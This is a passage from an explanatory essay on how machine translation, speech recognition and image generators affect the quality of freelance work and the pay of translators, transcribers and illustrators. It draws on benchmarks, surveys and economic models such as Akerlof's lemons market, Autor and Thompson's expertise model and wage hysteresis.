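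In 2023 money, the median had fallen by about £11,300, from £23,800. The survey has no figures for the years in between, so it doesn't show exactly when the fall happened. But image generators reached the public only in 2022. Demirci and colleagues estimate that image posts dropped by 17 percent. Even if AI had cut incomes by the same percentage by 2023, that would have lowered the median by about £2,600, less than a quarter of the total fall.

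The researchers point to the pandemic and Brexit instead. More than half of respondents said demand for their work in the UK or the EU had changed after Brexit, and almost all of these said it had changed for the worse. CREATe recruited artists through professional networks both times but, as in the European translators' survey, the respondents weren't necessarily the same people.

Inflation has probably reduced the real value of some illustrators' fees too. In the Creative Boom survey, 18 percent of illustrators had never raised their rates, and one with more than 20 years' experience said rates hadn't changed in 25 years. Older software may also have lowered fees. A commenter on the Daily Cartoonist article remembers teaching comic publishers to colour pages in Photoshop in the early 1990s, only for the publishers to hire young enthusiasts at a third of the commenter's rate. This is one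 person's memory, but it closely resembles what translators say about post-editing.

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) finds early signs that American artists as a whole are shifting between tasks rather than immediately losing jobs or pay. This is consistent with the marketplace studies, because "artists" includes many people who don't sell images, and employers change staff and salaries more slowly than clients change freelancers.

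### Illustrators who sold the human hand

Some illustrators did well in 2025 by making visibly handmade work. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection* describes a revival of woodblock prints, linocuts, hand-lettering and uneven lines. The Central Illustration Agency in London signed a Japanese woodblock printmaker, the agency IllustrationX took on a linocut artist, and Spotify used hand-drawn illustration in its yearly Wrapped campaign. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, an illustrator and printer said that the spread of AI images had brought in more customers. Some clients also wanted evidence, and 24 percent of respondents in the Nikkei survey said they had been asked to prove that they hadn't used AI.

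Nobody has measured the premium. The account relies heavily on agents and designers, who have reason to promote handmade work, and it gives no incomes or fees. AI Central itself accepts that making a living from illustration became harder in 2025, especially for competent illustrators without a distinctive style. The losses of top-rated freelancers on Upwork are compatible with this, because a high rating there shows that past clients were satisfied, not that the illustrator's style is hard for a machine to imitate.

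## Does quality fall, and why do buyers accept it?

Quality often doesn't fall. The best machines now translate ordinary text between many widely used languages at least as well as professional agencies, and people often like unlabeled AI pictures as much as human ones. Machines still do worse with some languages, specialist terms and poor recordings. Even then, buyers may accept the cheaper version because the errors do them little harm or they can't spot them.

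### Machine translation against professionals

The broadest comparison comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where each year companies and research teams translate the same set of new texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with deliberately difficult news articles, social media posts and speech, as well as some fiction. The organisers also ordered translations from professional agencies. Professional annotators then marked the errors in each version and, for most language pairs, scored it from 0 to 100.

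Fifteen language pairs included a human translation, which reached the top group in only six of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or beat the human translation in ten. The table shows some of the scores.

| Languages | Human translation | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
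| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |

The human translations may not have had the revision that a published novel or a sworn translation gets. Different sponsors also hired different agencies, so the low Russian score may partly reflect the agency. But routine commercial translation is still a relevant standard, because agencies are turning this kind of work into post-editing.

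Human translators recently lost their lead over machines. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed detailed error counts from the 2022 to 2024 rounds, where only English to German has figures for human translations in all three years. A human translation ranked first for that pair in 2022 and 2023, but the better of two human translations ranked sixth in 2024. Machines have also improved since the 2025 round, so the remaining human leads may have shrunk.

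A translation with fewer errors doesn't necessarily read better. For the 2025 round, a researcher with translation experience rechecked 40 documents in Serbian. Gemini's translations had clearly fewer errors than the human ones, but about 4.2 percent of the words in the human translations were in passages the researcher found exceptionally idiomatic, compared with about 3.5 percent in Gemini's.

A good average can also hide serious mistakes. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples that leading systems get wrong. For instance, Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses when translating "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Contributors searched for such failures, so the collection doesn't show how common they are.

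Errors are common in some systems. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports at least one accuracy problem in 56 percent of 5,000 real-use samples translated by the team's previous model. An AI judge counted the problems, and many may be minor. The new model reduced the share of samples with mistranslations by 43 percent.

Models are still weak on specialist terms. In a 2026 competition on English-Turkish scientific texts, they were well behind human experts at following expert terminology, according to the *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*, a summary from FAU, a German university.

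### Is a corrected draft worse than a translation from scratch?

A machine draft corrected by a person can be better than what either could produce alone. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, used a small language model to rank entries in the 2026 WMT round. Only two language pairs, Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, had both a corrected draft and a human translation from scratch. In both pairs, the corrected draft ranked first and the translation from scratch ranked 15th.

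The researchers warn that an AI judge may prefer text that stays close to the source, as corrected drafts usually do. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirms earlier findings of a similar bias in untrained crowd workers, who favour literal machine translations and mark down human ones that depart from a model answer. The gap between first and 15th may therefore reflect freer wording as well as errors.

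Correctors also miss serious errors, as van Tellingen and colleagues' experiment showed, and a better draft doesn't remove this problem. The developers of AIDA Agents, a translation platform, report in the *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* of the European Association for Machine Translation that 70 to 98 percent of segments in an industrial test were ready to publish without correction. Someone still has to find the 2 to 30 percent that weren't.

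### Transcripts

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of transcripts by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. The rate depends heavily on the recording. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 16.9 percent on meetings recorded with headsets and 36.4 percent on meetings recorded with a single distant microphone.

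On 25 recordings, purely human commercial transcription services were only a fraction of a percentage point more accurate than Whisper. A service that combined software with human work was the most accurate, so machine drafts don't have to make transcripts worse.

Accuracy also depends on the speaker. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from five large technology companies on interviews with Americans. The average error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. Today's systems probably make fewer errors on the same recordings, but speech was still the hardest kind of text to translate in the 2025 WMT round. Kocmi and colleagues think errors in the automatic transcripts were the likely cause.

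Speech recognition can also produce sentences that nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in roughly 1 percent of Whisper's transcripts. Of these inventions, 38 percent were harmful, for example because they added violence. When the WMT organisers prepared their 2025 test, they had to go back to an older version of Whisper for some recordings because the newer one had invented text or left out the punctuation. An invented sentence can be grammatical, so a corrector may not notice it without listening to the audio.

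### Pictures

For *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander showed about 11,000 people a mix of human and AI pictures. The median participant identified 60 percent correctly, while guessing would give about 50 percent. AI made six of the ten best-liked pictures, including the top two. But Alexander had chosen strong AI pictures, and a client who types a request into an image generator won't always get one as good.

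Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025) came closer to a real commission in *The power of generative marketing* by giving the same briefs to commercial freelancers and image generators. The best AI images did better on creativity and on how well they followed the brief. In a separate field test, an AI banner advertisement attracted up to 50 percent more clicks than a human-made stock photograph.

So AI can match or beat professional work on a single advertising image. These tests don't cover a picture book that needs the same character on thirty pages, or a client who wants one detail changed and everything else left alone.

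### When does a buyer take the cheaper version?

A buyer who cares only about costs and benefits to the business will take the cheaper version when:

*saving > value of the lost quality*

Any saving is enough reason to choose a cheaper version that is just as good, but if it is worse, the choice depends on how much its errors cost the buyer.

Suppose a web shop and a hospital each need a 1,000-word translation. At rates typical of Belgian agencies, a translation from scratch costs €90 and a post-edited machine translation costs €50. Suppose also that the post-edited version contains one more serious error on average.

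The error might cost the web shop €10 through a return or a lost sale. In the hospital's instructions for patients going home, it might have a one in 50 chance of causing an injury. If an injury costs the hospital €10,000 in treatment and compensation, the expected cost of the error is €200.

| | Web shop | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from post-editing | €40 | €40 |
| Expected cost of the extra error | €10 | €200 |
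| Net result of choosing post-editing | €30 gain | €160 loss |
| Better choice | Post-editing | From scratch |

The same hospital might sensibly choose post-editing for its canteen menu, where a mistake rarely matters.

Under the same rule, a worse product can lower the price of a better one. The web shop values the extra quality of a translation from scratch at €10, so it will pay at most €60 for one when post-editing costs €50. A translator who used to charge €90 would have to cut her rate by a third to keep the job, even though her work is as useful as before. If post-editing became €10 cheaper, the most she could charge would fall by another €10.

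### When the buyer can't judge the work

The buyer can apply the rule correctly only if they know how much quality is lost. A German company that orders a Korean translation may have no employee who can read it. The company can see the €40 saving on the quote but has to guess at the errors in the translation.

The translator or agency could explain the difference in quality, but has an interest in selling the more expensive service. Agencies told Palmer and her colleagues that clients often mistake expert advice for self-interest, and that they have to keep reassuring clients they aren't against automation. Clients who distrust the advice then choose mainly on price.

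Even people who know both languages disagree about quality. *Hy-MT3* describes a test in which ten professional annotators scored three translations of each of 217 texts in Chinese or English. The average annotator agreed with the expert verdict on only 54.7 percent of the pairs of translations compared. Some of the translations may have been almost equally good, but a client would have the same difficulty telling them apart. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also found low agreement between human annotators, which varied with the language and the type of text.

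The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how a market can lose its good products when buyers can't judge quality. A lemon is a bad used car. Sellers know whether their cars are lemons, but buyers don't, so they offer only what an average car is worth. Some owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer even less, which drives out more good cars.

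The same thing can happen to translations. Suppose clients value a careful translation at €110 and a careless one at €50, and half of translators are careful. A client who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, €80. A careful translator who could earn €70 elsewhere will stay, but she gets €30 less than her work is worth to the client. One who could earn €90 elsewhere will leave. If all the careful translators can earn €90 elsewhere and leave, clients will expect only careless work and pay at most €50. They will also lose careful translations that they valued at €20 more than the translators needed to earn.

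Palmer sees signs of this in translation, where lower-quality post-editing is pushing out work tailored to the client. But clients couldn't read their translations before AI either, so that alone can't explain the recent changes. Machines may have made the problem worse by increasing the supply of cheap work and making its faults less obvious. Older machine translations were often clumsy enough to put off any reader who knew the language, while modern systems can get a number or a name wrong in a sentence that reads well.

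Akerlof pointed to guarantees, brand names and licences as ways for sellers to signal quality. Translators can also rely on long relationships, because a client who has had no complaints for ten years has some evidence that the work is good. New labels seem to help less. Agencies sell "transcreation", a freer adaptation of marketing texts, as a premium service, but Palmer reports that many buyers struggle to understand what they get for the extra money. Judging by agencies' own descriptions, transcreation generally involves the same tasks as ordinary translation.

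Cheap automatic checks might make quality easier to see. Tencent's AI evaluator agreed with the experts in 59.9 percent of the pairs, more often than seven of the ten annotators did. But developers can train a translation system to score well on such checks. In the 2025 WMT round, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic measures in all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human judges. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this may be because its developers had used similar measures in training.

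### How low rates can lower quality

The discount for post-editing can itself make the work worse, because it pushes translators to hurry.

A translator who wants to earn €35 an hour at €0.05 a word has to correct 700 words an hour, which gives her about 103 seconds for a 20-word sentence. If the agency cuts the rate to €0.03, she has to correct almost 1,170 words an hour and has about 62 seconds per sentence. In that time she has to read the source and the draft, compare them, look up any doubtful term and make the correction.

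The easiest way for a translator to save time is to skip checking sentences that look right, but those sentences may contain exactly the errors the client needs her to find. Agencies that pay only for the segments she changes make this more tempting, because checking a correct sentence earns her nothing.

A client who later finds mistakes may blame the translator or the machine when the real cause was the low rate. If he decides that post-editors don't add much, he will offer even less for the next job. Low pay can therefore produce the poor work that seems to justify it. The size of this effect is uncertain because none of the experiments described so far varied translators' pay.

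### When someone else pays for the error

The earlier example assumed that the hospital paid the full cost of an injury, but a patient who misunderstands the instructions might suffer at home and never file a claim. Suppose the hospital bears only a tenth of the €10,000. The extra risk of error then costs it €20 on average, which is less than the €40 it saves, so it chooses post-editing. The total expected harm is still €200, but patients bear €180 of it. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality.

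Medical errors of this kind are a real risk. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* study, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) checked Google Translate's translations of 647 sentences from emergency department instructions. They judged that 2 percent of the Spanish sentences and 8 percent of the Chinese ones contained errors that could cause significant harm. Nobody had corrected these translations, and machine translation has improved since then, so the figures don't describe current post-editing.

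An asylum applicant can lose even more. *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), an article on the news site Rest of World, describes a Pashto-speaking woman who told US officials that she had gone through an event alone. A court rejected her claim because her written statement suggested instead that other people had been with her. A translator later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we", a mistake that harmed the woman regardless of who had chosen the tool.

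Transcription can create the same problem. A company that buys automatic transcripts of interviews may be satisfied with their average accuracy, even though the software misreports the words of speakers whose accents it handles badly. Laws and contracts can prevent some of this harm by requiring a minimum quality, but otherwise the buyer has little financial reason to pay for a better version.

### The case for "good enough"

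Society can still gain when buyers accept lower quality. When the web shop gives up €10 worth of quality to save €40, it saves resources worth more than the quality it loses. The translator may earn less, but that alone doesn't make the shop's choice wasteful.

The argument is even stronger for text that nobody would have paid a person to translate. In the 2025 WMT round, the organisers spent about $32 on GPT-4.1's translations of the main test set, roughly a million source words across all language pairs. Post-editing a million words at €0.05 each would cost €50,000. If translating a million words of customer reviews would bring a shop only €5,000 in extra profit, it wouldn't pay for post-editing, let alone translation from scratch. Machine translation lets foreign customers read those reviews without displacing any paid work.

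This defence is strongest when readers know that a machine translated the text and can ask for a better translation if a decision depends on it. It is much weaker for discharge instructions that a hospital used to have professionally translated, because the patient may have no other version and no way to spot mistakes.

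## Why does correcting pay less than making?

A translator who corrects a machine draft still has to know both languages, yet agencies commonly pay her about 40 percent less per word than for translating from scratch. The time the draft saves can justify some or all of this discount. But correcting can also pay less per hour, perhaps because the machine now does the task that kept other people out of the job.

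### How automation raises or lowers the value of expertise

*Expertise*, a 2025 economics paper by Autor and Thompson, models a job as a bundle of tasks. In the model, whoever holds the job has to do every task that a machine can't. For example, most professionals file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for.

In the model, all tasks fall on one scale of expertise, and people can do any task up to their own level but none above it. The hardest task in the bundle still done by people is therefore a barrier to entry.

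Suppose 1,000 people have expertise levels spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a job consists of tasks at levels 1, 4 and 8.

| Task the software takes over | Hardest task left | People who qualify |
|---|---|---|
| None | Level 8 | 200 |
| Level 4 | Level 8 | 200 |
| Level 8 | Level 4 | 600 |

If software takes over the level 4 task, the same 200 people can spend more time on the hardest work. They produce more and, in the model, earn more. If software takes over the level 8 task, 400 more people qualify. Pay then falls because the workers are less scarce, even though the software has made each of them more productive.

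In the mathematical version, *e* is a worker's expertise and *φ* is the level of the job's hardest task. Machines can do expert tasks up to a level *I*, which rises over time. While *I* is below *φ*, only people with *e* ≥ *φ* can do the job, and the wage rises with *I* because machines do more of the easier work. When *I* reaches *φ*, no expert task is left for workers. The wage suddenly drops to the unskilled wage, and employment jumps because anyone can do the remaining work.

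The model therefore predicts that automating a job's expert tasks lowers pay and raises employment relative to other occupations, while automating its inexpert tasks has the opposite effects.

### Two kinds of clerk

Autor and Thompson's main example is a pair of American occupations that lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting software took over much of the basic bookkeeping, such as recording transactions, and left bookkeeping clerks with the problems that needed specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost the calculations and record-keeping that had required training, and were left mainly with counting, weighing and stocking.

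| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |

Inventory clerks were the better-paid group in 1980, but by 2018 they earned about a third less than bookkeeping clerks.

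Both cases have other possible explanations. Online retailers needed many people to handle stock, which would have created jobs for inventory clerks regardless of any change in their expertise. But a boom in demand would normally raise pay, so it can't explain the fall in their pay on its own. Bookkeeping clerks may have lost jobs because software let fewer of them do all the bookkeeping that businesses wanted, which Autor and Thompson accept as a plausible alternative. Their formal model predicts only that employment in a job like bookkeeping shrinks relative to jobs that have become easier to enter, so it doesn't by itself explain an absolute loss of half a million jobs.

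### The test across 303 occupations

To test the model more widely, Autor and Thompson measured expertise across occupations using the vocabulary of official American job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They classed a word as expert if it was rare and occurred mostly in one field. "Elasticity", for instance, appears mostly in economics, while "pernicious" is also uncommon but could appear in almost any field.

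They then matched tasks with similar meanings, since the later descriptions seldom repeat the earlier wording. This showed which tasks each occupation had lost, kept and gained. File clerks, for example, had stopped operating keypunches and started entering data into computer systems.

The table compares 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018 and shows the changes in pay and employment associated with two kinds of change in an occupation's tasks. A standard deviation measures how much expertise typically varies between occupations.

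| Change in the occupation's tasks | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10 percent | +3.3% | +14% |

More tasks went with higher pay and more jobs, as expected if employers needed more work done, while more expertise went with higher pay but fewer jobs, as the model predicts.

These are correlations. To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson calculated how expertise in each occupation would have changed if computers had removed all of its 1977 routine tasks. Pay fell in the occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it.

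The same test gave a weaker result for employment. Across 300 occupations, the estimated effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. It became significant only when Autor and Thompson left out four occupations whose employment had collapsed, among them telephone operators and some textile machine operators. They acknowledge these cases conflict with the model, which assumes every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do.

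### Translators lost pay and jobs

Translators' pay fits the model better than their employment does. The Financial Times argues that AI took over the creative task of conveying meaning in another language and left translators with more routine, less specialised work. Pay fell, and some translators report that less skilled people are taking the post-editing jobs they refuse.

But the model predicts that employment would rise, and translators' share of American employment has fallen. Medical transcription also lost both jobs and pay, so it departs from the model in the same way. In this respect, both trades look more like telephone operators than inventory clerks.

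In the model, employment also shrinks slowly after its initial jump, as machines advance further and other jobs become more attractive. That could explain a late decline, but growth in the number of American translators slowed when Google Translate became popular, with no sign of the initial jump.

### Can falling demand explain the difference?

*Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay by Autor and Thompson for general readers, suggests how pay and employment could fall together. A change in the expertise a job requires affects the supply of qualified workers, while a change in the number of tasks affects demand for their work. If a machine lets more people do a job and leaves less of it to do, both changes lower pay. Employment also falls if the drop in demand outweighs the increase in qualified workers.

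The formal model assumes that the price elasticity of demand is above 1 for every occupation, which means roughly that a 1 percent fall in price raises orders by more than 1 percent. This rules out a weak response to lower prices as a source of falling demand.

Suppose clients order 1 million words a year and translators complete 500 words an hour, so the work takes 2,000 hours. Machine drafts then raise their speed to 830 words an hour, the 66 percent gain that Terribile found in one agency's records, and the price falls by 40 percent. The last column assumes that clients use 30 percent of the machine's output uncorrected, close to the share of tasks that Chinese businesses reportedly leave to technology alone.

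| Price elasticity | Words ordered | Hours if people correct every word | Hours if 30 percent goes uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 million | 1,560 | 1,090 |
| 1.0 | 1.67 million | 2,010 | 1,410 |
| 1.5 | 2.15 million | 2,590 | 1,810 |

If people correct every draft, a demand elasticity of 1 is just enough to maintain hours of work. Once clients use some drafts uncorrected, hours fall even at an elasticity of 1.5. These figures are illustrative, because none of these studies measured the elasticity of demand for translation. But they show how translation could grow quickly while translators lost work.

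The comparisons by Llanos-Paredes and Frey and by Yilmaz and colleagues are fairly strong evidence that demand fell. In the marketplace records Yilmaz and colleagues used, the number of jobs fell but prices didn't change significantly. If automation had mainly let more people work as translators, prices should have fallen and the number of jobs should have risen.

However, if falling demand alone can lower pay, the fall in translators' pay is no longer good evidence for the expertise model's claim that their job needs less expertise. Data on who does the work would be better evidence. The ITI survey found less experienced translators more engaged with post-editing, and Siddiq and Zhang found that freelancers' profiles became less important to clients after ChatGPT's release. Both results are consistent with a lower barrier to entry, but neither shows how many newcomers there are or how much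 they have lowered pay.

### Does correcting need less expertise?

Reading the machine's draft critically may take as much expertise as writing a translation. In the Czech subtitles mentioned earlier, a machine might make two characters address each other with the informal "you" when they should still be formal. The line is grammatical and easy to follow, so the corrector needs the same knowledge of Czech and of the series to notice the error as a translator starting from scratch needs to avoid it.

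If correcting a text properly takes all the skills that translating it does, the barrier to entry is unchanged and the model doesn't explain why pay would fall. But people without a translator's training may correct differently. Language technology experts made more edits than the translation group, and *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* suggests this may be because some correctors lacked the specialised knowledge to identify errors. The number of edits doesn't show which group's version was better.

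Buyers can lower the barrier to entry for correctors even when a good correction takes as much skill as before. An agency that can't tell a thorough check from a quick one may hire anyone who returns fluent text on time, and many more people can do that than can correct well. A hospital that tests its correctors and has a second translator review their work would keep the barrier higher, even if it used the same translation software. The expertise needed to get post-editing work therefore depends partly on the quality floor the buyer enforces.

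Autor and Thompson's measure would probably miss this distinction. Among the tasks that had disappeared by 2018, they list one for transcribing-machine operators: "Types message heard through earphones." The task scores below average in expertise because the measure is based on the words in the description, which are all common, and not on how hard the recording is to understand. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that they tend to underestimate expertise when ordinary words describe specialised work. A task described as "Compares the translation with the original" would pose the same problem.

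### Paying people less because they used AI

Clients may also pay less simply because they know a machine helped. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants consistently gave lower pay to workers who used AI than to those who didn't. They did so for different tasks and kinds of worker, whether or not they thought the quality was the same. Some studies used hypothetical payments, and others used real payments to gig workers.

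Two of the 11 studies in an earlier version of *The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) isolate the effect of the label particularly well. The researchers randomly assigned AI labels to the same posts, and the bonuses were real. Since the posts didn't differ in quality, a lower bonus for those labelled as AI can't reflect worse work.

According to Kim and colleagues, participants cut the pay of workers who used AI because they thought these workers had made less effort and contributed less of the core intellectual or creative work. Workers who kept control of the main creative task avoided most of the cut.

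Paying for effort can be fair, but the worker's pay then depends more on how much time the client thinks AI saved than on how much it actually saved. Suppose an illustrator charges £100 for a drawing that takes four hours, and AI saves her one of them. If the client cuts the fee to £75, she still makes £25 an hour. But if he wrongly assumes that AI did nearly everything and pays for one hour's work, she gets £25 for three hours, or about £8 an hour.

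Post-editing is especially exposed to this kind of penalty because the machine drafts every sentence and the client can't see the work of checking it.

An experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gives some independent support for the penalty. People who had worked with AI assistance ranked 20 real workers, using profiles that showed how accurate each worker had been in a first job and how much they had relied on AI. The evaluators earned more if their scores matched the number of correct answers the workers gave in a second job, yet they still marked down those who relied more on AI. This may not be pure prejudice, because if two workers are equally accurate, the one who relied less on AI may know more and could do better when the AI is wrong.

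These experiments can't establish how much of the discount for post-editing comes from such attitudes. They mostly concern workers who choose to use AI, whereas an agency that orders post-editing usually supplies the machine draft. Agencies also negotiate prices with clients and compete with each other, unlike study participants awarding a bonus. But a buyer who believes that correction deserves less pay will find it easier to ask for a discount and to dismiss a translator's objections.

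Kim and colleagues found that the penalty shrank when the employment contract didn't permit pay cuts. Few freelance translators have that protection, because agencies can set a new rate with every job.

### When the faster time sets the price

Pay can also fall when the work still takes skill and nobody looks down on AI, because freelancers who work faster can afford to charge less. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi online freelancers between May and August 2025. They worked mainly in design and media, software, or marketing and writing. Of the 30, 21 used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups.

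One student had moved from graphic design to academic writing because AI could now do basic tasks in two minutes. He said that "the easier the work became, the more the pricing came down." Freelancers in his circle used to have an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5, but people were now charging $1, $2 or $3.

Hasan calls the problem an "adoption bind". For example, a logo might sell for $5 and take two hours by hand or one hour with AI. The first designers to use AI double their hourly pay. Once most designers use it, they can halve their price and still earn as much per hour as they did before.

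| Stage | Price of a logo | Hourly pay with AI | Hourly pay without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few designers use AI | $5.00 | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| Most use AI and compete on price | $2.50 | $2.50 | $1.25 |

Each designer is better off using AI at both stages, but because the designers compete with each other, the client gets the benefit of the time saved. The designers would keep more of that benefit if their work were hard to replace, or if demand grew so much that clients had to compete for them.

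AI can lower an offer even if the client never uses it. A woman who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing told Hasan that clients offer her less and, when she asks why, say they could do the work themselves with AI. Even if they couldn't do it well, the claim is enough to lower her pay if she can't afford to turn down the work.

The interviews are better evidence of how this happens than of how often. Only three participants described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. The former designer first blamed inexperienced freelancers who underbid others, and only then AI and template sites such as Canva. Most participants were students, whom Hasan recruited through personal networks and Facebook groups, so established professionals may have had more power to resist. Hasan presents the adoption bind as a proposition to test.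 Platform data could show whether the price of a given kind of task falls as it becomes quicker to do.

### Do correctors lose their skills?

Deskilling can mean that a job requires less expertise, as in Autor and Thompson's model, or that workers lose expertise because they no longer practise it. The first can happen without the second. A translator who corrects drafts in the morning and translates novels in the afternoon may be paid an unskilled rate for the corrections without losing her own ability.

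Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that freelancers face both kinds at once. The position paper draws on earlier research and ongoing interviews, and it doesn't measure anyone's skills. Rajpal argues that freelancers learn mainly through paid work. When clients generate their own drafts and pay less for correction, a writer spends hours removing a machine's errors instead of writing. She has no employer to train her, and lower pay leaves her less time to train herself. If better AI then takes over the correction too, she has neither kept up her old craft nor learned a new one.

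The argument is plausible, but working with AI can also build skill. Autor and Thompson cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which AI tools substantially improved the performance of junior customer service agents by helping them reach mastery sooner. A novice translator might similarly learn from a machine's good solutions, though an expert has less to learn from them and more practice to lose.

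Customer service differs from post-editing, so this doesn't settle the question for translators. A good test would follow two groups with similar initial ability, one that mainly corrects drafts and one that mainly translates, and have both translate new texts from scratch every year. Comparing post-editors with other translators without matching them for ability would be misleading, because agencies may give post-editing to weaker translators. The test would also have to measure speed and quality separately, because a translator out of practice might work more slowly at first but just as well, and recover her old speed within weeks.

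The two kinds of deskilling differ mostly in when they affect pay. An agency can lower the rate on the day it redefines the job, while translators still have all their skills. Any loss of skill would come later, and would matter most to a translator who wanted to return to translating from scratch, which pays better. The pay cuts so far therefore don't show that translators have become less capable.

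### Why experienced software developers have done better

Software developers increasingly check code written by AI, much as translators check machine drafts. Yet the Financial Times reports that AI has so far favoured experienced developers and made them more productive. They spend less time typing code and more time coordinating people and AI agents and deciding what the software should do. This is a judgement based on the newspaper's reporting, not a study of wages, but it fits the expertise model well.

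Writing standard code is one of the easier parts of a senior developer's job, but it may be the most expert work a junior developer does. If AI takes it over, the difficult decisions remain, and few people can make them. Autor and Thompson predict that AI will raise senior developers' pay, lower entry-level pay, and possibly let more people into the field.

One of Hasan's interviewees, a web developer at a software company, describes a similar split but disagrees about entry into the profession. He says that AI has replaced all the junior positions, and that clients often build 60 to 70 percent of a project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer for the rest. A translation agency might also have a machine do most of the work, but it usually treats what remains as routine checking. A software client knows something is missing when the program won't run, while a client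 who can't read Czech may think the subtitles are finished.

Control over the tool probably matters too. A salaried developer who uses an AI agent doesn't take a pay cut for every line it writes, but freelance translators often receive a draft from an agency that has already lowered the rate. Rajpal expects freelance programmers to face something similar, with clients paying less for code review because they consider it easy, although spotting a bug in plausible-looking code can take more experience than writing the code.

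Even the senior developers' advantage may be temporary. In Autor and Thompson's model, an occupation's wage rises as machines take over its easier tasks, then drops once they can do the hardest one. Experienced developers' pay could therefore keep rising until AI became equally good at designing a system and deciding what it should do, then fall without warning.

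## What can keep pay low after the cause has gone?

Agencies cut rates when machines began to write the first draft. If those machines became less useful or more expensive, rates might recover, or they might stay low because €0.05 a word had become normal. Economists call it wage hysteresis when pay stays low after the cause has gone. They first used the idea of hysteresis to explain unemployment, and it works differently for the price of a skill.

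### From lost jobs to low rates

Unemployment in the European Common Market more than doubled in the 1970s and had doubled again by 1986. Oil prices and tight government budgets could explain why it rose, but they couldn't easily explain why it stayed high for so long. In *Hysteresis and the European Unemployment Problem*, Blanchard and Summers (1986) proposed that high unemployment can itself cause unemployment after the original shock has passed.

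Blanchard and Summers estimated how closely each year's unemployment rate followed the previous year's. For the United Kingdom between 1890 and 1985, the coefficient was 0.93. If unemployment was 10 points above its normal level one year, it would still be 9.3 points above it the next. With a coefficient of 1, the gap would never close. This is hysteresis in the strict sense, but they also use the word for values close to 1.

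The same arithmetic applies to a per-word rate. Suppose machine drafts lower the rate from €0.09 to €0.05, and the drafts then disappear. The table shows the rate in later years, depending on how much of the gap remains from one year to the next.

| Share of the gap that survives each year | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | €0.070 | €0.089 | €0.090 |
| 93% | €0.053 | €0.062 | €0.071 |
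| 100% | €0.050 | €0.050 | €0.050 |

No known study measures hysteresis in translation, transcription or illustration rates, so it is unclear which row is closest to the truth. Machine drafts are still cheap, so nobody can yet check whether rates would recover without them. Even current rates are poorly documented. Girletti and Lefer note that translators' associations seldom survey prices regularly, and that the law sometimes discourages them from doing so.

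The mechanism that Blanchard and Summers thought most promising depends on a distinction between insiders, who have jobs and bargain over wages, and outsiders, who want jobs but have no say in wages. Suppose 20 of a firm's 100 workers lose their jobs in a recession. When demand recovers, the other 80 can ask for higher pay instead of letting the firm hire the 20 back, so pay recovers but employment doesn't. This mechanism doesn't carry over to freelancers. Freelance translators have the opposite problem, because an agency can offer a job to anyone who will take it at the current rate.

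Something else would therefore have to keep the rate low. Buyers might refuse to pay more, or their contracts might prevent it. Lost skills, careers and training places can also do lasting damage, but mainly to people's incomes rather than the rate. A translator who has left the trade may earn less for the rest of her life even if the rate for translation recovers.

### The price a buyer remembers

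Once a client sees €0.05 a word as the normal price, a return to €0.09 looks like an 80 percent increase, although the original cut was only 44 percent. Such an increase is hard to justify to a client who never noticed what was wrong with the cheaper version.

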